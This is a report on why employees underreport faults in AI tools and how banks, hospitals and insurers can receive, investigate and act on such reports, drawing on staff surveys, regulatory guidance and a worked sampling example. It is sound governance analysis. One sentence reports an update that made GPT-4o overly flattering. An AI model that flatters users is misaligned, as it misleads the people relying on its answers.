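Some staff would feel safe reporting a problem but see no point. In 2025, 729,423 people answered the annual staff survey of the NHS, Britain's public health service. An analysis by Patient Safety Learning, which campaigns for safer care, found that 71.1% of respondents would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.49% were confident that their organisation would address them. The gap was similar for concerns of any kind. Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published* reports that 60.29% felt safe to speak up and 47.59% expected the organisation to act, both slightly down on the year before.

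Encouragement from managers has not ended under-reporting. About 86% of NHS staff said that their organisation encourages them to report errors and near misses, yet 39% did not agree that they hear about changes made as a result. In trusts (NHS organisations) that provide community care, 76% of staff said that their employer acts to stop reported errors happening again, compared with 55% in ambulance trusts. Community staff were also more likely than ambulance staff to feel safe speaking up. The survey cannot show that acting on reports makes staff feel safe, but the two are probably related.

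Staff can rate their workplace's safety culture highly and still report few incidents. *Patient safety culture in Chinese nursing homes* found that staff answered 86.5% of questions about safety culture positively. But at one of the homes, only 5.3% of frontline staff had an adverse event formally on record in the previous year. Interviewees said reporting was futile because managers gave little feedback and changed little, and that managers might blame the person who reported. The low figure may partly mean that little went wrong at that home. The researchers had no independent count of events, like the American inspector general's, to check it against.

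The belief that speaking up would make no difference also came up in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, and NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* lists it as the third most common reason for silence. This belief may often be accurate. The American hospitals made 11 known changes after 94 recorded events of harm. A nurse who had seen her own hospital respond that way would have good reason to spend the time on her patients instead of reporting.

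Employers often depend on an AI system's developer to fix it, so a loan officer who asks for a better model may wait months for one. Unless someone explains the delay, she will probably conclude that nobody read her report.

### Doubt about whether it counts

Staff often do not think of what they have seen as something to report. In the 2012 study, hospital administrators said that staff had not perceived 62% of all the harm events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Fear, or a belief that reporting is futile, could explain some of this second group.

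The administrators may have found it easier to blame a misunderstanding than their own hospital's culture, but nurses describe the same uncertainty. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, includes a survey of 229 nurses in Jordan. Only 52.8% were confident that they knew what counts as a medication error, and 51.5% thought that an error had to be "serious" to be worth reporting. Nurses who believe this will leave out near misses, the reports a safety team most needs to act before someone is hurt.

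Clearer definitions would help only up to a point, because even injuries that are clearly not a normal part of care, such as broken hips, can go unreported. The inspector general also found that American nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and put a resident in hospital.

This doubt is likely to be greater with AI. Medicine has had decades to agree on what a medication error is, yet the inspector general found that definitions of harm still vary so widely that one hospital would record an event that another would ignore. A bank employee who sees an odd credit score has far less to go on. The score may be wrong, or it may reflect something in the file that she has not noticed. It may also be the sort of error the bank expected and accepted when it approved the model. She cannot tell from one case which of these is true, so she may reasonably wait for a second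 or third, and by then have forgotten the details of the first.

### Causes particular to AI

Staff have some reasons not to report a faulty AI system that apply less, or not at all, to a wrong drug or a dishonest colleague. Surveys have measured some of the underlying conditions, such as distrust and lack of training, but the claim that these conditions stop staff from reporting faults rests mostly on argument. The surveys below polled nurses and other health workers, so their percentages should not be applied to banks and insurers.

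Deference to the computer is the cause with the strongest psychological evidence. Psychologists have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice with too little checking, in experiments with pilots and doctors. The experiments measured bad decisions rather than reporting, but it seems safe to infer an effect on reporting, because someone who believes a wrong answer has nothing to report. It is less clear how far nurses defer to AI in practice. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026) reports a survey by Nurse.org, a website for nurses, in which 22% trusted AI tools to support safe care. The figure was 53% among nurses who used the tools and 12% among those who did not. Users may trust the tools because they work, or because people stop questioning what they see every day. Of the nurses with some exposure to AI at work, 60% said their employer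 had not trained them adequately, and many would therefore not know what a typical error looks like.

Staff who do catch an error may correct it without reporting it. In a 2026 survey by Philips, which sells medical technology, 65% of healthcare professionals said they had corrected AI-generated misinformation, according to EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*. The figure doesn't show how many of those corrections led to a report, but there is reason to suspect that few did. A nurse who deletes a wrong sentence from a draft note has already protected the patient, so an incident form would seem to her like extra work about a harm that did not happen. The insurance adjusters who quietly moved misfiled claims to the right department behaved in the same way.

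Staff may also be unable to prove that an output is wrong. In National Nurses United's 2024 survey, which drew more than 2,300 responses, half said their employer used software to score how sick patients are and how much nursing they need. Of that half, 69% said the scores differed from their own assessments, the Advisory Board reports. The union wants "an immediate pause" on AI in health care, but the survey by Philips, which has the opposite interest, also found that most health workers had caught AI making mistakes.

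Disagreeing with a score is much easier than showing that it is wrong. Kennedy and Cockerell's *I'm a neurology ICU nurse* describes an intensive-care unit where software scored each patient on a scale with no upper limit. Nurses had previously been able to argue that a patient was too sick to share a nurse, but they could not argue with a number that nobody understood. This is one nurse's testimony about staffing, but any employee faces the same difficulty when a system gives no reasons. A report that a patient received the wrong drug can cite the prescription, whereas a report that a risk score is too low may have only the nurse's judgement to support it. McKinsey's *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing* reports that 42% of nurses in the consulting firm's own 2026 survey said that transparency about how AI makes decisions would ease their concerns, while 54% asked for evidence that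 AI improves quality and safety.

Fear of being blamed for overriding an alert also deters staff from reporting. A nurse who follows an alert can say that she followed the protocol if the patient suffers, but if she overrides it, she is responsible for the decision. The emergency nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient took that risk, and a doctor happened to be close enough to support him. Reporting a faulty alert can expose a nurse to this blame, because the report has to include what the nurse did about it. In April 2026, the American Nurses Association, a professional body, convened a panel of nursing leaders that discussed who would be responsible when AI influences care. A common worry was that nurses could put their licences at risk, according to a summary by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). The association presents these findings as the shared judgement of experts,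 so they show that the fear exists among nursing leaders but not how many nurses act on it.

Software may also record what a nurse does. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing staff reported behavioural tracking. A nurse who thinks a system logs every time she overrides it may prefer to do so as rarely as possible. That would make the tool look better than it is, since managers could read a low override rate as a sign that staff agree with it.

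Staff may also stay silent about errors made by unapproved tools, though the case for this rests on reasoning alone. Suppose a bank employee pastes a customer's file into an unapproved chatbot, and the chatbot invents a missed payment. To report the error, the employee would have to admit breaking bank policy and perhaps data protection law. The employee will probably correct the error and say nothing, even though colleagues may be making the same mistake with the same chatbot. Unclear rules make this worse, because staff who do not know whether they broke a rule may assume that they did. In a 2026 survey of 2,240 American nurses by Incredible Health, a company that matches nurses with employers, only 8% said their employer had a clear AI strategy, according to beSpacific's *Annual State of Nursing Report*.

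Some argue that confidentiality terms also discourage staff from reporting. Employees commonly sign agreements not to disclose their employer's business, and a software supplier's contract may treat details of how its product performs as a trade secret. An employee has probably never seen the supplier's contract, so they cannot tell what it forbids. The evidence is often confidential too. A screenshot of a claims tool misreading a medical record also shows the record, so an adjuster who sends it to the software's developer might expose a customer's diagnosis. Removing the personal details takes time and may delete the words the tool misread.

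## Where a concern can be reported in a bank, a hospital and an insurer

Large banks, hospitals and insurers already have channels for reporting faulty models, harm to patients and unfair treatment of customers. Most of these channels are older than the AI systems now in use, and each covers some AI faults but not others, so employees have to work out whom to tell. The three cases below are invented, but the channels in them are those of American organisations.

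### A credit score at a bank

A loan officer at a large bank notices that a new credit model gives low scores to self-employed applicants whose accounts look healthy. Her manager in the business unit that uses the model is the obvious person to tell first. He will listen to almost any problem that gets in the way of lending, and he may be able to approve an override for one applicant. But he can't change the model, and if the unit is meeting its targets, he may not think the problem is worth passing on.

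He could pass it to the model risk management team. These teams used to work from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. They need enough knowledge to find the faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about a change.

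The loan officer does not meet this description. She knows her customers better than the statisticians do, but she can't examine the model, her job is to make loans, and she has no influence over whoever owns the model. Her observation can inform an effective challenge, but somebody else has to make it. The supervisors say that users' feedback can help improve models, and that business managers may question a model's assumptions when its results are unexpected. They leave each bank to decide how a front-line employee's doubts should reach the experts.

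If her doubts do reach the team, it can run an outcomes analysis, which compares what the model predicted with what borrowers did. This could miss a real problem for two reasons. The model may be accurate enough across all borrowers to stay within the bank's performance thresholds while doing badly for the self-employed, who are a minority of them. The bank also can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The loans her manager approved by overriding the model are therefore unusually useful evidence, if the bank recorded the overrides. If those borrowers mostly repaid, the model was probably too harsh, although a manager presumably picks the most promising cases to override.

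If a vendor built the model, the team may never see its code or data. The supervisors still advise banks to monitor such models and check their results. They also accept that a bank may do little more than list and monitor a model it considers immaterial, so a fault in a small lending product may go unaddressed for a long time.

The compliance department would ask whether the model breaks the law. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, national origin and several other characteristics, but self-employment is not one of them. On the facts so far, compliance could fairly call this a business matter. That would change if the loan officer noticed that most of the affected applicants came from one country, or that the bank's refusal letters, which must give the main reasons for a refusal, gave reasons she knew to be untrue. Whether the fault is reportable can therefore depend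 on which details she mentions.

The Federal Reserve and its partners say that internal auditors should judge whether a bank's model risk management is rigorous and effective, and should generally not repeat the validators' work. Internal audit is therefore the wrong place for a complaint about a score. But the loan officer could go to the auditors if she had reported the problem in March and nobody had recorded it by September.

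In a listed company, the board's audit committee also has a reporting channel. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the committee to take complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, and to let employees submit them confidentially and anonymously. A complaint about a credit model can qualify if the bank also uses the model's scores to estimate the loan losses in its accounts, though a loan officer is unlikely to know whether it does. Companies commonly run this channel through their general hotline, so whoever reads the complaint there has to notice its connection to the accounts.

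### Generative AI and agents at a bank

Suppose instead that the loan officer's complaint is about a tool that summarises applications and has invented a missed payment. The April guidance does not cover this tool, because the supervisors excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to choose suitable controls through their existing risk management. They also excluded software that only follows fixed rules, so a program that freezes an account after three foreign payments isn't a "model" either.

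This makes sense to a specialist, but the person at the desk can't easily apply it. A statistical score, a generated summary and a rule-based warning may all appear on the same screen, and she may not know which is which. A model risk team that follows the guidance could tell her that two of the three are someone else's responsibility. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), complained that bankers were left to settle such matters alone. In April, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It announced that the agencies would ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

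The OCC has since filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework published on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners evaluate AI in banks. The title is misleading because the OCC, following a 2026 executive order, uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that the government used to call artificial intelligence, together with their expected progress. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and it suggests ranking them by what could happen if they fail, more than by how advanced they are. For example, the OCC says that a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

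*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a bank may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, write down what would require human review or suspension, and include incidents and compensation to customers in its internal reports. The owner is the most useful of these for a loan officer, because a particular person is then responsible for the summary tool. But the OCC set no new requirements for banks, and naming an owner would not help her if only the technology department could identify that person.

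Regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Banks may keep better records of the AI incidents their staff report if they expect examiners to ask about them.

### A drafted note at a hospital

After a software update, a hospital's note-writing tool starts listing patients' discontinued medicines as current. A ward nurse spots one, a blood thinner, in a draft and deletes it.

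Nurses learn to use the chain of command when a patient seems to be in danger. The nurse tells the charge nurse, who can go to the nurse manager or the supervisor on duty, and then to the chief nursing officer or a senior doctor. The chain is meant to settle a disagreement about one patient quickly, so it suits a case like the sepsis alert in Nevada, when the question was whether to start the fluids. It doesn't suit the note-writing tool, because once the nurse has deleted the line, the patient is not in danger and a supervisor has nothing to decide, but the tool will make the same mistake on the next ward.

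The incident-reporting system is a better fit, because it also accepts near misses and the patient-safety officer's staff read the forms. But it is hard to know where to put an AI fault on a form made for other things. If a nurse chooses "medication error", the report could go to the pharmacy, and if she chooses "equipment", it could go to the engineers who maintain pumps and monitors. She might also skip the form and call the IT helpdesk, which may close the request once it has confirmed that the software is running. Three nurses who saw the same fault could easily report it to three departments, each of which would have a single odd case.

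An AI committee could put these cases together, if the hospital has one and departments know to tell it. The main American guidance on this is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. CHAI (2025) announced it on 17 September 2025. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, notes that the guidance is not binding.

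The two organisations advise each hospital to set up formal oversight of its AI tools and to put someone with technical expertise in charge. The hospital doesn't have to create a new committee for this. The oversight group could include people from incident reporting, IT, compliance and the relevant clinical specialties, and representatives of staff and patients. It should keep the board informed of possible adverse events.

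Under quality monitoring, they recommend a process for telling leaders and vendors about adverse events and continuing errors, with clear channels for hospitals to report problems to vendors. Under "Voluntary, Blinded Reporting", they recommend that hospitals treat AI events like other patient safety events and record them in their internal incident systems. Where appropriate, a hospital should then send the details, without names, to an independent body such as a patient safety organisation, which collects confidential reports from many hospitals. Their examples of what to report are unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a serious loss of performance after an update. The nurse's complaint matches the last example almost exactly. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, also lists adding AI incidents to existing safety reporting systems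 as a step for hospitals.

This is sensible because nurses already know where the form is and don't have to decide whether the software was at fault. But the existing system's weaknesses will also affect AI reports, and in 2012 it missed most harm. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals consider changing the kinds of incident they track. A category for AI or software that suggests or writes something would probably help this nurse more than a new committee.

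The word "blinded" could mislead her. It means hiding the hospital's identity and patients' details from others in the field, so her manager could still learn who filled in the form. The section on training covers how to use each tool, its limits, and where to find the hospital's AI policies, but not how to report a fault.

The guidance may also lead hospitals to check tools like this one less often. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise more frequent checks of tools that inform clinical decisions, and say that periodic checks are enough for tools that help with administration or documentation. This is a reasonable use of scarce staff, but a doctor may prescribe based on the medicine list in a note. If the hospital tests its note-writing tool only occasionally, the nurse's report may be the first sign that the update broke something.

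### A refused treatment at a health insurer

A nurse who reviews requests for a health insurer finds that an AI tool keeps recommending that the insurer refuse inpatient rehabilitation to stroke patients. She suspects that it misreads "walks with help of two staff" in the hospital's records as "walks". At most health insurers, a nurse reviewer can approve a request but sends possible refusals to a medical director, who is a doctor employed by the insurer. She sends one of these cases to the medical director with a comment, and he approves the treatment.

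When a medical director rejects the tool's mistaken recommendation, the patient gets the right answer, but the insurer may learn nothing from it. The director's job is to judge whether this patient needs this treatment. The fault remains unless someone counts how often doctors reject the tool's recommendations and reads their comments. If a hurried medical director accepts the recommendation instead, the mistake may come back as an appeal, which usually goes to a different team. The appeals staff may notice that they are reversing many refusals for stroke patients but not know that software recommended those refusals.

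The actuaries, who estimate what claims will cost and help to set prices, could also see signs of the problem, because spending on rehabilitation would fall below their forecast. They might ask why, but an insurer has less reason to question a saving than a loss. They are the right people to tell about a faulty pricing model, but they can do little about a model that misreads medical records.

An insurer's compliance department handles possible breaches of insurance law. In most states that have guidance on AI, it refers to the NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), a model bulletin, or standard text, that each state's insurance commissioner can issue to insurers. The commissioners expect every insurer to have a written programme for any AI, built or bought, that makes or supports regulated decisions, and to put senior managers who answer to the board in charge.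 They suggest that insurers consider committees drawn from several departments and rules for "monitoring, auditing, escalation, and reporting".

A nurse reviewer's concern would fall under that phrase, but the commissioners let the insurer decide what the phrase covers. One company might tell reviewers to report every suspected misreading to a named person. Another might write rules only for passing problems from the committee to the board, and still have a programme that covers escalation. As examples of departments for the committee, the commissioners list business units, product specialists, actuaries, data scientists, underwriting, claims, compliance and legal, but not doctors or nurses. An insurer can add them. Without them, a health insurer's committee may struggle to see why the difference between "walks" and "walks with help of two staff" matters.

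The bulletin's definitions also affect what looks reportable. Insurers are supposed to reduce the risk of an "adverse consumer outcome", meaning a decision that harms a consumer and violates the insurance standards the state enforces. Those standards forbid inaccurate decisions, so a refusal based on a misread record should count. But when the medical director overrules the tool, the insurer makes no bad decision, so there is no adverse outcome to report. A hospital would call the same event a near miss. The commissioners also measure potential harm by its economic effect on the consumer. By that measure, the harm is very small when a stroke patient loses two weeks of rehabilitation and later wins an appeal.

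In the bulletin, the commissioners also ask insurers to describe how they detect and correct errors in predictive models, and a compliance officer could use that passage to justify collecting reports of near misses. For systems bought from vendors, they suggest contract terms that cover audit rights and the vendor's cooperation with regulators. They don't suggest a term requiring the vendor to receive and answer fault reports from the insurer's staff, so an insurer that wants one has to negotiate it.

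By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to a list by the NAIC (2026). Hawaii was the most recent, in December 2025. California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance on AI. The other 22 states, including Florida, Ohio and Georgia, had neither, though their ordinary insurance laws still apply.

Regulators are also testing the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions for examining insurers. The trial was to run from March to September 2026, according to *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* by Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues. Its results are meant to inform both financial reviews and market conduct reviews, which look at how an insurer treats its customers. The regulators planned to invite comments on a fifth version in September, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI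 Evaluation Playbook* (2026).

States don't have to use the tool. In InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025), Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, called it part of learning what companies are doing and what controls they have. Minutes published by the NAIC (2025) record another commissioner telling an industry representative that the association cannot make any state take part. Even so, the law firm Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises companies to treat a request as an early examination that could affect what regulators look at later. Under the bulletin, regulators can already ask to see an insurer's written programme, policies and training materials. If they asked how many faults staff had reported in the past year, an insurer with a written protocol but no reports would have to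 explain why there were none.

### Smaller organisations

A community bank, a rural hospital or a small insurer may have no model risk team, AI committee or data scientists. Its staff may only be able to report a concern to a manager or a general hotline, which an outside company often runs. The person who takes the call expects an allegation of misconduct and asks who did what, when, and who saw it. These questions are hard to answer when the concern is that software misreads records. The report may then go to human resources, who deal with people's behaviour, or to a lawyer who sees no violation.

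Official guidance mostly asks less of small organisations. The April guidance on model risk is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, the Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to use the structures they already have, and the insurance commissioners want each programme to be proportionate to the insurer's use of AI. Nobody could expect a bank with 60 employees to assemble independent experts to challenge a credit score it rents from a vendor. Small banks may still face questions from examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, lists of documents and risk levels for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

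A small organisation could easily do some of what large ones do. It could name one person to receive reports about each AI tool, tell staff who that is, and give that person the vendor's contact details. It could give the hotline operator the same information. Britain already has named people for whistleblowing in general, with senior "champions" at larger banks and "guardians" in the health service. The named person would only need to write the report down, notice when a second one arrives, and send both to someone who can investigate or suspend the tool. They would not need to understand the model.

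| | Large bank | Hospital | Health insurer | Smaller organisation with only a hotline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to hear | Manager in the business unit | Charge nurse | Medical director | Manager, if the employee trusts them |
| Specialists | Model risk management | Patient-safety officer, and an AI committee if there is one | Data science team, actuaries for pricing models, and an AI committee if there is one | Often none; the vendor has the expertise |
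| What the specialists usually treat as reportable | Poor performance in something that counts as a "model" | Harm or a near miss | A decision that harms a customer and breaches insurance standards | A breach of the law or the code of conduct |
| Route for suspected wrongdoing | Compliance, internal audit, or the audit committee if it affects the accounts | Compliance or a hotline | Compliance or a hotline | The hotline |
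| Main American guidance | April 2026 guidance on model risk; OCC framework for generative AI and agents | Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Model bulletin, in 24 states and the District of Columbia | The same texts, with lower expectations |
| Binding? | No, though supervisors can act on unsafe practices | No | The bulletin restates laws that are binding | No additional duties |
| AI fault most likely to get lost | A generated summary or fixed rule that no team regards as a model; a fault affecting one group of customers | An error that staff correct in a draft, or report to the pharmacy, engineers and IT separately | A bad recommendation that a doctor overrules | Any fault with no person to accuse |

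## How a concern is investigated and who can stop the system

Once a concern reaches someone who can act on it, that person has to find out whether it is true and decide whether the system should keep running in the meantime. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021) divides the work into four steps: receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. These international guidelines cover every kind of misconduct, but a report about an AI system needs extra steps because the evidence can disappear quickly and the system may repeat its mistake during the investigation.

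A hypothetical health insurer uses an AI tool to compare medical records with policies, and denies about 4,000 claims a month on the tool's recommendation. When the insurer approved the tool, it decided that at most 5% of these denials could be wrong. A claims reviewer who handles patients' appeals finds nine denials in one month that she thinks are wrong, and reports them.

| Step | What goes in | Who acts | How it commonly breaks |
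|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The report and a way to reach the reporter | Whoever runs the channel | An automatic reply goes out and nobody reads the report |
| Sorting by urgency | The possible harm, the number of people affected, and whether it is still happening | A small group that includes someone who knows the tool | The group treats the report as an IT fault or a personal grievance |
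| Saving evidence | Inputs, outputs, settings and version number | IT staff and the developer | Routine deletion or an update happens first |
| Technical reproduction | The saved inputs and the same version | Technical staff with no stake in the tool | Staff run the current version once, get a correct answer and close the case |
| Temporary restriction | The likely harm of carrying on and of stopping | The tool's owner or an executive on duty | Nobody knows who has the authority |
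| Decision | The findings and the limit set at approval | A committee or an accountable executive | The tool's sponsor decides, or changes the limit |
| Answer to the reporter | The finding and the reasons for the decision | The investigator or the channel's staff | Everyone assumes that someone else has replied |
| Record for the board | The finding, the decision and whether the repair worked | Compliance or internal audit | Directors see only the number of reports |

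### Receiving and sorting the report

The acknowledgement should tell the claims reviewer that a person has read her report and who is dealing with it. European law sets deadlines for replying to some reporters. The insurer should also use the acknowledgement to ask for missing facts, especially the date and time of each denial, because these identify the version of the tool that produced it. If she reported anonymously, the insurer can do this only if the hotline lets reporters check for messages.

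Someone then has to decide how urgent the report is. ISO defines triage, the initial assessment of a report, to include "taking preliminary measures", so an organisation can limit a tool's use before anyone proves it is faulty. ISO suggests considering how likely and how severe the harm is. With AI, the number of people affected can matter more than how badly each person is harmed. A wrongly denied claim for a $300 scan can be more urgent than an accusation of bullying, because the tool may be making the same mistake hundreds of times a month.

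Debevoise advises companies to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because an otherwise baseless one may contain a legitimate concern. For example, a reviewer who writes that the computer is denying everybody is exaggerating, but if she attaches nine claim numbers, they are worth checking.

### Saving the evidence

Evidence about an AI system may last only weeks, whereas investigators of a theft can usually check the accounts months later, and in a harassment case they can interview the people involved. Some AI developers delete customers' prompts and responses after 30 days or never store them, and hotline cases commonly stay open for weeks. The insurer should therefore save the evidence on the day the report arrives, before anyone has judged the report's merits.

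*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need: logs of what the system did, its documentation, access to the system, and information about any tools it used. Ideally, they would have access to the exact version that produced the bad output, running under the same conditions. The insurer has the medical records and the denial letters, but the developer probably has the model and the history of changes to it. The developer may be slow to hand these over, since they could show that it was at fault. Unless the contract gives the insurer a right to them, it depends on the developer agreeing to share them.

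Deployers can keep some evidence themselves. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Under this standard, an organisation keeps event logs at least while a system is in use. The standard's examples of what to log are the time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside its intended range. A log with only these would not help the claims reviewer much, because a wrongful denial looks like any other and falls well within that range. She needs a log of every output and the system's version number.

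Mistakes by AI agents are even harder to investigate, because they may come at the end of a long series of actions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends treating such an incident as a sequence of steps and saving the agent's message history, execution logs and reasoning, along with a record of the systems it was connected to. The paper describes storing all this efficiently as an unsolved problem. At a hospital or an insurer, these records would also contain many patients' details, so the organisation would have to restrict who could read them.

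### Reproducing the fault

Technical staff then try to reproduce the fault. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer doesn't rule out a fault. Suppose the tool misreads a particular medical record one time in ten. Someone who runs that record once has a 90% chance of getting the right answer, and might conclude that the reviewer was mistaken. They would have to run it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

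Conditions may also have changed since the problem occurred. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer service agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice when limits on the number of requests block the lookup. An investigator who tested the agent at a quiet time would find nothing wrong.

The developer may also have changed the model since the fault occurred. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each seemed beneficial. An insurer's investigator, who cannot see the training data or the list of changes, has much less chance of explaining a fault. But if the insurer knows how often the tool fails, it can decide whether to keep using it without knowing why it fails.

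### Measuring how often it happens

The reviewer's nine cases are not enough to answer that question. If the tool were exactly at its approved limit, about 200 of the month's 4,000 denials would be wrong, so nine wrongful denials could come from a tool that works as approved or from one that is wrong half the time. The reviewer sees only the denials that patients protest, which are probably more doubtful than the rest, and she misses any wrongful denials where the patient gave up. She also doesn't know how many denials were correct, so nobody can work out an error rate from her nine cases, even if all nine are wrong.

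The insurer therefore draws 200 of the month's denials at random. Doctors who had no part in the original decisions review the files. Before they start, they agree that a denial is wrong if the policy covered the treatment, given the facts in the file at the time. They don't see the tool's reasons, and the insurer mixes in some claims that it paid so the doctors can't assume every file is a denial.

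They find that 30 of the 200 denials were wrong, or 15%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, and the usual formula for a 95% interval shows by how much:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.05

The true rate is therefore probably between 10% and 20%, or 400 to 800 wrongful denials a month. At 5%, the doctors would have expected to find about ten wrongful denials, and the chance of finding 30 or more would have been less than one in a million. The reviewer was right that there was a problem, though she could not have proved it from her own cases.

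The overall figure can still hide a fault that affects one group, such as the bank's self-employed borrowers. If denials of stroke rehabilitation make up 2% of the total, only about four of the 200 files will be about them. When a reporter names a kind of case, investigators should sample those cases separately.

The sample also doesn't show whether the tool caused the errors. Staff may have entered the wrong policy, or the hospital may have sent incomplete records. Investigators can look for a common cause in the logs of the 30 wrongful denials. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI agents' failures into system factors such as training and instructions, contextual factors such as poor information, and errors in how the agent understood the task or carried it out. These categories would suit a claims tool fairly well, and they help investigators decide who has to make the repair.

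### Deciding and answering

The people who receive this result may include the executive who chose the tool and will look bad if it fails. If the investigator works for that executive, she may be reluctant to report 15%. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology addresses part of this problem in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. The person who bought a tool has much the same interest in the result as the person who built it, so deployers should exclude buyers too. The executive can challenge the findings, but someone else should choose the sample and define what counts as an error.

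A written limit also helps. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that an organisation document acceptable error rates, among other criteria, when it tests a system. Without a written limit, the insurer's managers would have to decide whether 15% was acceptable after seeing that result, with the tool's savings already in the budget. The sponsor might reasonably object that people make mistakes too, and under the same standard an organisation should take the performance of non-AI processes into account. The doctors could settle this by re-examining a sample of denials that staff made without the tool.

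After a repair, the insurer has to check that it worked, which takes more files than finding the fault did. Suppose the doctors examine another 200 denials and find eight wrong, or 4%. The interval runs from about 1% to 7%, so the true rate could still be above the 5% limit. If the rate is really 4%, the doctors would need about 1,500 files to be confident that it is below the limit. An insurer that restores the tool after a second small sample risks restoring one that still makes too many errors.

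The reporter should then hear what happened. *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program* presents a survey on misconduct in general, especially fraud, by ACFE and The IIA, professional bodies for fraud examiners and internal auditors. It drew 1,600 responses in December 2022 and January 2023. One respondent had reported a personnel issue, was "left in the dark" about the result and lost confidence in the programme. Employers often say little after a personnel case, partly to protect the accused. An AI case may involve no accused person, so the insurer can tell the claims reviewer that the error rate was 15% and explain what it has done about it. If the insurer decides to keep the tool, Debevoise recommends explaining the costs and risks of the alternatives where appropriate.

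ISO also tells boards to review information about the reporting system at planned intervals. A Canadian fraud examiner told ACFE and The IIA that the person who judges a complaint's merit is frequently a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive, so a company can dismiss a complaint without its board hearing of it. Two-thirds of organisations in the survey judge their hotline partly by the number of complaints it receives. In that number, the reviewer's nine denials would count as one report, the same as a minor complaint. Directors need to see the finding and the decision in each case, including cases that managers dismissed.

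### What the standards ask for

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation should have a process for employees and contractors to raise concerns about its role with respect to an AI system. The process should offer confidentiality, anonymity or both, and have qualified staff with the power to investigate and resolve concerns. The organisation should also respond within an appropriate time and protect reporters and investigators from reprisals. Investigators need this protection because a finding against a popular product can damage their careers.

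An organisation should plan how to tell users about incidents and find out whether it must notify authorities. If a supplier's system does not perform as intended, the organisation should require the supplier to correct it. The organisation can also document a plan to return to an earlier version or turn off features when a system fails. However, the reporting process is one of the standard's reference controls, and organisations don't have to use all of them, so a certificate of compliance doesn't guarantee that a bank has a channel for AI concerns. The standard is spreading, and Slovenia's edition of the European version, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), came out in May.

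ISO 37002 is far more detailed on reporting, but it covers wrongdoing, which ISO defines as an act or omission that can cause harm, including a risk to public health and safety. A tool's mistake is not in itself wrongdoing by anyone. ISO tells organisations to identify which other process will handle reports that fall outside a whistleblowing system. An organisation that skips this step could reject the claims reviewer's report because it accuses nobody.

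NIST's framework has the most detail on shutdown. NIST's *Manage*, a set of suggested actions, covers bypassing or deactivating a system when, for example, its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance or it can't be repaired in time. It suggests setting these thresholds in advance, keeping backup systems, preserving material for legal and technical review, and deciding the criteria for returning the system to use. It also suggests giving users a way to report problems and telling affected people about incidents and errors.

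NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those changes would not affect the advice on shutdown, but the new version could change that advice for other reasons.

None of the three documents specifies who should be able to stop a system or how quickly. NIST tells organisations to assign the responsibility but lets them choose who holds it.

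### A separate channel for AI or a general one

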